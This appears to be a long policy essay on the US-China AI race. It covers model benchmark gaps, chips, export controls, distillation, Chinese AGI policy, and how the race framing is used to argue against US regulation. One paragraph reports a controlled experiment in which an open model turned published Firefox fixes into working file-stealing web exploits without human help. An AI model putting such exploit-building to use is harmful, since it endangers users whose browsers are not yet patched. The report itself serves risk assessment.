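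High scores don't guarantee good work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

All these tests leave out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The first Chinese model to beat o3's score on Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, arrived in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen after its announcement, although OpenAI changed o3 between the two. More recently, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than the public one.

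### Chips, money, electricity and people

Other measures cover what goes into AI and how people use it. Some of the figures below come from the Stanford index, as summarised by The Next Web and by Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The chip comparison comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance.

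| Measure | United States | China | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power received since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues, from chip imports |
| Computing power produced by the leading chip designer | 25 (Nvidia) | 1 (Huawei) | 2026 estimate, Somala and Bye |
| Notable new AI models | 50 | 30 | April 2026, Caixin Global |
| Share of the world's AI patent filings | Not given | 69.7% | April 2026, The Next Web |
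| Industrial robots installed | 1 | 9 | April 2026, The Next Web |
| Electricity generated, in terawatt-hours | About 4,400 | About 10,000 | 2024, national statistics |

Counting chips by location does not show who uses them. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips this year, and its flagship chip has half the performance of an H100, so Chinese companies may be renting more computing power than Huawei produces. American chips also help Chinese models find customers. Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) points out that the cloud services behind America's advantage give those models a platform.

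American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025. In 2024, private investment was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to the previous edition of the Stanford index. These totals leave out Chinese government funds and what large companies in both countries spend from their own revenue.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's power construction could help it narrow its gap with the United States. But China also needs chips to train models, and its data centres need more electricity for the same work because their chips are less efficient. If American data centres run short of power before China gets enough chips, electricity will matter much more than it does now.

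The number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web. This figure counts new arrivals, so a country that already has many of the best researchers could stay ahead for years while its advantage shrinks. China produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 41% of the top papers, but published research can help developers in either country.

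Adoption by firms is especially hard to compare. In a McKinsey survey for 2024, 82% of organisations in North America and 75% in Greater China used AI in at least one part of their business. When the U.S. Census Bureau asked American firms in mid-2025 whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, about 9% said yes. The wording of the question evidently affects the result more than the country does. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a newer survey that found China strong in the physical uses of AI. The robot figures also suggest this, although many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

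Military AI has no comparable public score. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Such records don't show how well the systems would work against a capable enemy. American systems have at least been used in recent wars, while China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

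The importance of each measure depends on what a country wants, so they can't be added together. Ding would give the most weight to adoption. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI. If so, the distance to the best American model is a poor measure of their success. Rankings of the best model also don't show how many good developers a country has. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a setback at one Chinese company would do little to slow the country.

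### What DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 showed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. The news cut the value of American technology stocks by about $1 trillion. On Epoch's index, R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, but lower than o1, released that December, so it was between one and four months behind OpenAI.

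Epoch estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI announced a month later, scored almost the same but took nearly 90 times as many. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about eight times as many as R1 and scored two points higher. The American figures are rough, and Grok 3's training may have been unusually inefficient, but R1 showed that a company could get close to the frontier with far less computing power than its rivals.

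DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, at less than $6 million. Many people took this to be the full cost of a frontier model, but the company said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market that American rules allowed Nvidia to sell there until October 2023, so R1 didn't prove that export controls had failed, as some people thought. DeepSeek also published its methods, which American companies could then use with many more chips. Efficiency gains of this kind therefore help a follower catch up but don't necessarily put it ahead.

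R1 mattered less in practice than the reaction to it suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn American companies their money.

Moonshot got close to the frontier with K3 by making its model much bigger as well as more efficient. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model yet. To save computing power, it uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or smaller networks, for each piece of text. SemiAnalysis reports Moonshot's estimate that K3's design makes about 2.5 times better use of extra computing power than that of its predecessor, K2.

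The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that people see. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's own announcement, acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

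K3 wasn't especially cheap either. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices are weak evidence about computing power because a company can sell a model for less than it costs to run. Still, K3 gives little support to the idea that Chinese developers can match American ones at almost no cost.

### Have chip controls preserved the lead?

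American export controls are an imperfect test of whether a country can stay ahead by denying technology to its rival, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

The controls have kept China short of chips. Chinese manufacturers can't buy the machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres to estimate its power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably held, and concluded that it had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the largest American data centre, has about 14 times as much.

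The chip shortage has affected Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Yet a four-year gap in chips has led to a gap of less than a year or so in models. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Another is that Chinese companies can get around the controls. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that at a hearing in April 2026, the chairman of the House committee on China called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement". Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The evidence therefore covers only a partial denial of chips, and supporters of the controls can reasonably say that nobody has tried a full one.

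The controls have also encouraged China to replace American chips. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that some Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they can get them legally, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre. Critics see this as the policy's main drawback, because it gives Huawei customers and revenue that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. But if each of those chips has half the performance of an H100, the new centre will have about as much computing power as the one Cottier and Bye studied. Switching to Chinese chips has made China less dependent on Nvidia but has not yet ended the shortage.

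According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and American AI companies moved at the same time in November 2026 against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models. He expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives nine months as the upper limit. K3 was already eight or nine months behind when Fable 5.2 came out. Most of the increase in the lead came from faster American progress, before the new restrictions could have had much effect.

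### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain how companies with fewer chips stay so close. On 8 September 2026 three U.S. security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

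Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The public evidence fits both accounts. A company can't distil a model before it can use it, so heavy distillation would leave Chinese models a few months behind American ones, which is where they are now. Ordinary imitation of published research would produce the same lag. K3's wins over American models on some tests suggest that Moonshot did more than copy, since a student model doesn't usually surpass its teacher without further training. The November restrictions won't settle the question either, because the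 United States is restricting distillation and chips together. If Chinese progress slows, it will be hard to tell how much each restriction contributed.

### A lead and a vulnerable browser

None of these figures measures whether people are safer. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which Epoch researchers gave published security fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Developers release such fixes before every user has installed them. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw it repaired, then built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, with no human help, although the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

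The American lead let Firefox's developers use Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did, but every published fix also gave attackers a clue to the flaw. Users' safety then depended on how quickly they got the update, and a model several months behind the frontier was good enough to exploit a flaw before the update arrived.

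## What Chinese plans and spending show

China competes with the United States in AI, but a race to AGI would also require Chinese leaders to believe that AGI is achievable fairly soon, want to reach it before the Americans do, and move money and chips towards it from other uses. People who describe such a race often assume, as American analysts once did about Soviet missiles, that AGI would be so valuable that Beijing must be trying to get it first.

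### How to read a Chinese plan

Chinese policy usually starts out vague. The Communist Party and the State Council set broad aims in a five-year plan or in documents called "opinions" on a single subject. Ministries turn these into action plans with targets, and provinces and cities add subsidies, competitions and research institutes. Officials can learn from a phrase in a five-year plan what they may safely spend money on, but the phrase doesn't commit anyone to spending a specific amount.

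Local officials also have their own reasons for adopting a slogan. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says regional leaders must deliver jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor may therefore open an AGI institute mainly to create jobs.

Amadori and colleagues mention a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics as a sign of growing government interest. The announcement came from the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, which promised loans, investments and other financing over five years to companies in the AI supply chain. This is large-scale industrial policy rather than a budget for AGI.

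The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, doesn't publish its debates, and a secret AGI programme wouldn't appear in a public plan. A very large programme would be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips, which China is short of, and outsiders can already estimate the size of Chinese data centres from satellite images. A smaller programme could stay hidden, and so could a decision to start a large one next year.

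### What the government asks for

The State Council's AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, calls for the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The targets are for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

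Later plans are similar. In September 2026 the industry ministry published a plan to put AI coding tools and platforms in more than 20,000 major software firms by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. On 19 October a State Council meeting called for application-driven innovation to extend AI+, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The targets in these plans are mostly about how many companies use AI, whereas a government that expected AGI within a few years would probably set some targets for how capable its best models should be.

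China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, mentions AGI in one clause. Qian translates it in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* as "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The clause includes no deadline, budget or responsible agency, and the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out. By comparison, the draft plan mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*.

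Transformer also found no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project of the American kind would need. Official figures support this. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) quotes an industry ministry official as saying that China had 2,185 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of June 2026. If the ministry counts 16-bit calculations, as Chinese agencies usually do, that equals about 2.2 million H100 chips. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger has less than 4% of that. But the ministry's figure a year earlier was 788 exaFLOPS, so capacity nearly tripled in twelve months. If the government did decide to centralise computing power, it would have far more chips to requisition than it had in 2025.

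Chinese officials often compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies. Transformer quotes an article by China's top economic planning body that puts AI beside the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *A vision for AI development* (2026), from the state magazine *Beijing Review*, uses the same three examples. The comparison suggests that officials expect to gain from AI by using it widely. It is also compatible with a belief that the stakes are high, since Chinese schoolchildren learn that their country fell prey to foreign powers after it missed the Industrial Revolution. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, an analysis for the German research institute MERICS, that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology.

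### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "for general use". The phrase can mean AGI in the American sense, or just AI that is useful for many purposes, like a chatbot that can write both letters and code.

China's 2017 plan used the phrase in passing, in an item about mathematical models and theory, and foreign readers have argued ever since over whether this made AGI a national goal. Qian thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017 but is much harder to defend for the new Five-Year Plan. The next sentence of that plan tells developers to advance "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) alongside models for particular industries. China already has general-purpose models, so it would be odd to tell people to explore how to get them. The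 2026 phrase therefore probably means AGI.

It is still unclear what Chinese speakers mean by AGI. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese AI companies define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term goals. In business, the term can mean almost nothing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where the joke is that it is "all about bubbles".

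### *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. The 2025 paper became a book chapter in 2026. He starts from the premise that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He then interprets public statements and policies to compare Western talk of a race with how China describes and develops AI, and asks who benefits from the story.

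He found that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people telling it stand to gain investment, influence or lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a U.S.-China race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

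In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, call wider competition between the two countries inevitable for now. But they say most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. They also cite a 2024 Party resolution on reform and a 2025 law protecting private businesses, which suggest the government is loosening its hold on companies. A Manhattan Project would require it to direct them.

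This is good evidence about who uses the race framing in public, but weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders intend. A country that is behind and wants to buy American chips has little to gain from announcing that it means to win. The writer of the Transformer article worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a related paper, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent researchers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries about what could happen if governments never agree on what they are competing for. Some officials may be trying to reach superintelligence first while others think they are competing over an important but ordinary technology. Amadori and colleagues quote him asking whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of the bomb's destructive power.

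### Chinese companies that want AGI

Several Chinese companies openly share American companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the company Zhipu AI have both named it as their goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. This was unusually direct for the head of a large Chinese company, and American commentators soon noticed that Chinese executives were starting to talk about superintelligence.

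Chinese AI companies have large ambitions but smaller budgets than their American rivals. Transformer notes that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because Zhipu is a young company. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Even so, the big American companies together spend several times that amount every year.

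Many Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a different route from American companies, which hope to get there by automating AI research. Qian describes a Chinese preference for "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects three stages: AI that interacts with people through language, then agents that act in virtual worlds, and finally robots that act in the real one. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, found that China's leading state-funded AI institutes are exploring embodied approaches to AGI alongside large language models. If such an approach worked, an analyst who looked only for giant data centres could miss it.

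Qian thinks the chip shortage is one reason for this preference, since a theory in which robots and factories matter more than computing power suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. The race would also be slower under this theory, because robots take longer to gather experience than programs take to write code.

Chinese developers are also pursuing the American route, usually without calling it that. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It presented the work as a contribution to the AI+ targets. This weakens the argument based on the AI+ text, because researchers can do work that leads towards AGI under a policy that never mentions it.

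### The case that Beijing is serious about AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the opposing case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. It argues that spreading AI through the economy and building frontier models support each other. Widespread use brings in money and public approval, while better models make China less dependent on foreigners. On this view, a government can put adoption first in its plans and still be serious about AGI.

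The best evidence for the race framing is what Xi Jinping has told the Politburo. In 2018 he described AI as a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition, and in April 2025 he urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Chinese leaders do use the language of competition, but neither speech mentioned AGI, as far as published accounts show. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore holds for the race to superintelligence but would be wrong about rivalry in AI generally.

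The foundation also lists local programmes. Beijing's city government helped set up an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures to promote the field in 2023, including shared computing power and research on brain-inspired systems. Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. Some of the other examples are less convincing because the Chinese term for general AI is ambiguous. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held "general artificial intelligence" competitions for new applications. More than 120 companies entered the first, and few of them can have been trying to build AI that matches the human mind.

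Scientists who want AGI do have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising fields, which includes embodied AI and "swarm intelligence", closely resembles what leading Chinese scientists had been saying about the path to AGI. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but hasn't organised its policy around it. That fits the evidence better than claims that China is racing to AGI or doesn't care about it.

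China has until now encouraged its companies to give their AI models away, but its position may be changing. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek was partly state-owned by July 2026 and had no conventional business model, which suggests that investors expect the state to support it. That month Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. The leaders of Chinese AI companies said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. Graylin and colleagues think the companies may not have been told, officials may have disagreed, or the proposed limits may have been narrow. Strict limits would be a significant change, because governments guard technologies that they think give them an advantage over rivals.

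### The military programme

The Chinese military has been much more explicit about competing with the United States. Its planners expect "intelligentised" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI helps commanders understand a battle, controls groups of drones and speeds up decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that such warfare was approaching, accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and warned of a growing technological gap. Xi told the 2022 Party Congress that China should develop unmanned and intelligent combat forces faster. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use AI and large amounts of data to find and strike weak points in the American military.

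The United States is reacting to China too. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones, and said it was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. These documents are fairly good evidence that each side is building partly because the other is, as the definition of an arms race requires, although both militaries have an interest in describing a strong opponent when they ask for money. The documents don't show how much either side is spending, and none of these systems needs AGI.

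### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the rivalry

The Chinese government presents itself as the cooperative side. On 14 September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that rules for AI shouldn't become a way to lock in one country's lead. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

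The same newspaper openly praises Chinese models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presents Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team", under a heading about building governance on "strength at home". State media thus reject the idea of a race while celebrating China's position in it. Their articles reliably show what Beijing wants foreigners and its own citizens to hear, and they quote scholars whose views suit the article.

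Chinese scholars and executives disagree more when they speak for themselves, although they too work under censorship and many depend on state funding. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, thinks bringing practical AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand story of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, takes a similar view. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute for general AI, wants AGI but doubts that larger language models will lead to it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a focus on adoption suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers. None of them describes a contest in which the first country to reach AGI dominates the others.

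### Has American talk pushed China to race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of an AI race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, even if it isn't racing now. Game theory shows that this is possible in an assurance game, but doesn't establish that it has happened.

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, may have seen an early sign of this in July 2025, when the White House released its Action Plan while she was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The prophecy would come true in this way, with American words weakening the Chinese officials and scientists who favoured restraint.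 But this is one remark, made to an American by someone who may have hoped that Washington would soften its language.

If American talk strongly influenced Chinese policy, that policy should have changed in response. The AI+ Initiative came out a month after the Action Plan and did not mention AGI, but officials must have written most of it before the Action Plan was released. The Five-Year Plan's clause on AGI followed in March 2026, sixteen months after an American commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. That timing is consistent with American influence, but it could also reflect the success of DeepSeek R1 and the growing influence of Chinese scientists, and the plan's wording points to the scientists.

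The evidence that American actions have changed Chinese policy is better. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the new plan is the first since the October 2022 chip controls. Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) identifies technological self-reliance as one of the plan's main themes. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese AI companies had reorganised their work around the shortage of chips. Beijing already wanted independence, having set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, but the controls made that goal more urgent. With its own advanced chips, China could race more easily if it later chose to, and Washington would have less power to stop it.

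The controls have also damaged the trust that restraint in an assurance game depends on. Graylin and colleagues report that the Chinese experts they met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Their main grievances were export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies.

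## How the race has been used to justify U.S. policy

Supporters of many American policies have pointed to a race with China. These policies include the export controls that Chinese experts resent, bigger military budgets, looser rules for facial recognition, a ban on state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted books. Samm Sacks told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That is an exaggeration, since the argument has failed several times, once by 99 votes to 1, but it has also accompanied some very large changes in policy.

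### What speeches and filings can prove

Hearing transcripts, company filings, advertisements and lobbying reports include names and dates, so they can show who cited China, when, and in support of which policy. They are poor evidence of sincerity, because people could sign the same letter whether or not they believed it. They also can't show that the argument determined the outcome. A governor who vetoes a bill after a campaign about China may have worried about China, disliked how the bill was written, or listened to local employers.

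*When the chips are down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the argument from 2017 into Trump's second term. Drawing on newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, they found that technology companies had used the race to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The study collects cases where people used the argument, so it can't show how often companies got what they wanted without it. Liu presents much of their work in her article for Transformer.

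Evidence about whether people who invoke the race sincerely believe in it is rare and usually second-hand. According to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman may still have believed the rumour, even though it supported his case for funding.

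*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism". Witnesses and senators tied AI so closely to American innovation and democracy that it became harder to criticise the industry. Even so, in September 2023 the two senators who led the hearings, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most powerful models.

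### The regulation sacrifice

The race is most often cited as a reason not to regulate AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "regulation sacrifice", the belief that gaining a month matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gathered examples from hearings, executive orders and company filings since 2022. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", for instance, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

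Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether the race is real. Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that it is, and asks whether deregulation would help win it. The case for deregulation depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the lead outweighs the dangers of having fewer rules. Abiri thinks all three are false, but even someone who gave each an independent 70% chance of being true should put the chance of all three being true at only 34%.

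Abiri points out that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, and the American lead, measured in months, grew during 2026. But even the longer estimates put that lead at little more than a year, which is a short time to weigh against the permanent loss of a safety rule.

The second assumption is harder to test because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns pollution. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Manufacturers often have years to adapt to a pollution standard, while AI companies compete over months, so the finding may not apply to AI.

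How much regulation would slow American developers also depends heavily on the rule. A mandatory safety test that delayed the release of each new American model by two weeks would take up about 6% of an eight-month lead. The delays wouldn't add up as long as developers could work on the next model during the test. Making a company wait a year for a licence before it could start training would set it back much further. Cruz's phrase about European-style regulation could cover either kind of rule.

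For the third assumption, Abiri describes the dangers that regulation could reduce: cyberattacks and mass misinformation now, help with biological weapons somewhat later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. This part of the argument depends on the rules working, and some wouldn't. But a rule can be useful whichever country is ahead. If companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen their orders, Americans would be safer from a terrorist with a recipe for a virus, whether the recipe came from an American or a Chinese model.

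Abiri also sees a version of the regulation sacrifice in Beijing. When Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped a licensing requirement from the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is more circumstantial than for the United States, because the Chinese government doesn't debate its rules in public. The final version still required companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Many of these rules protect the Party's control over speech more than anyone's safety, but they contradict the common American claim that Chinese developers face no regulation.

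### From Facebook to the state AI laws

Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in April 2018 because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind them. According to Abiri, he had also prepared notes to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case a senator suggested it. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

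Despite Zuckerberg's warning about Chinese competition, the Federal Trade Commission sued to break up Facebook in December 2020. The agency lost in November 2025, partly because the judge found that Chinese-owned TikTok was a serious competitor. That finding supported Zuckerberg's claim about the competition, whatever his reasons for making it.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He noted that California was home to 32 of the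 world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't mention China. He may have had the race in mind, but concern for California's own industry explains the veto at least as well. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentions China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, brings it into every proposal. OpenAI asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. It also sought relief from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic backed the administration's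 effort to strengthen American dominance and warned that energy shortages could drive developers abroad.

The plan released in July 2025 included much of what OpenAI had asked for: quicker permits for data centres, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states with burdensome rules. It left out copyright. OpenAI's influence may be smaller than this overlap suggests, because the company was largely asking for things Trump already wanted to do. In January 2025, two months before OpenAI sent its comments, he had ordered his officials to remove barriers to American AI.

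The race argument's biggest failure was over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Several Republicans had objected to it because they wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians.

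After Congress refused to override state AI laws by statute, Trump tried to do so by executive order. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that his December 2025 order hit California hardest because the state had enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about advanced AI. The issue was still unsettled that November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that neither a president nor an agency could erase state laws, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

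AI companies would want a single national rule even without competition from China, because complying with one law is cheaper than complying with fifty state laws. Citing the race lets them argue that the rule is necessary for national survival.

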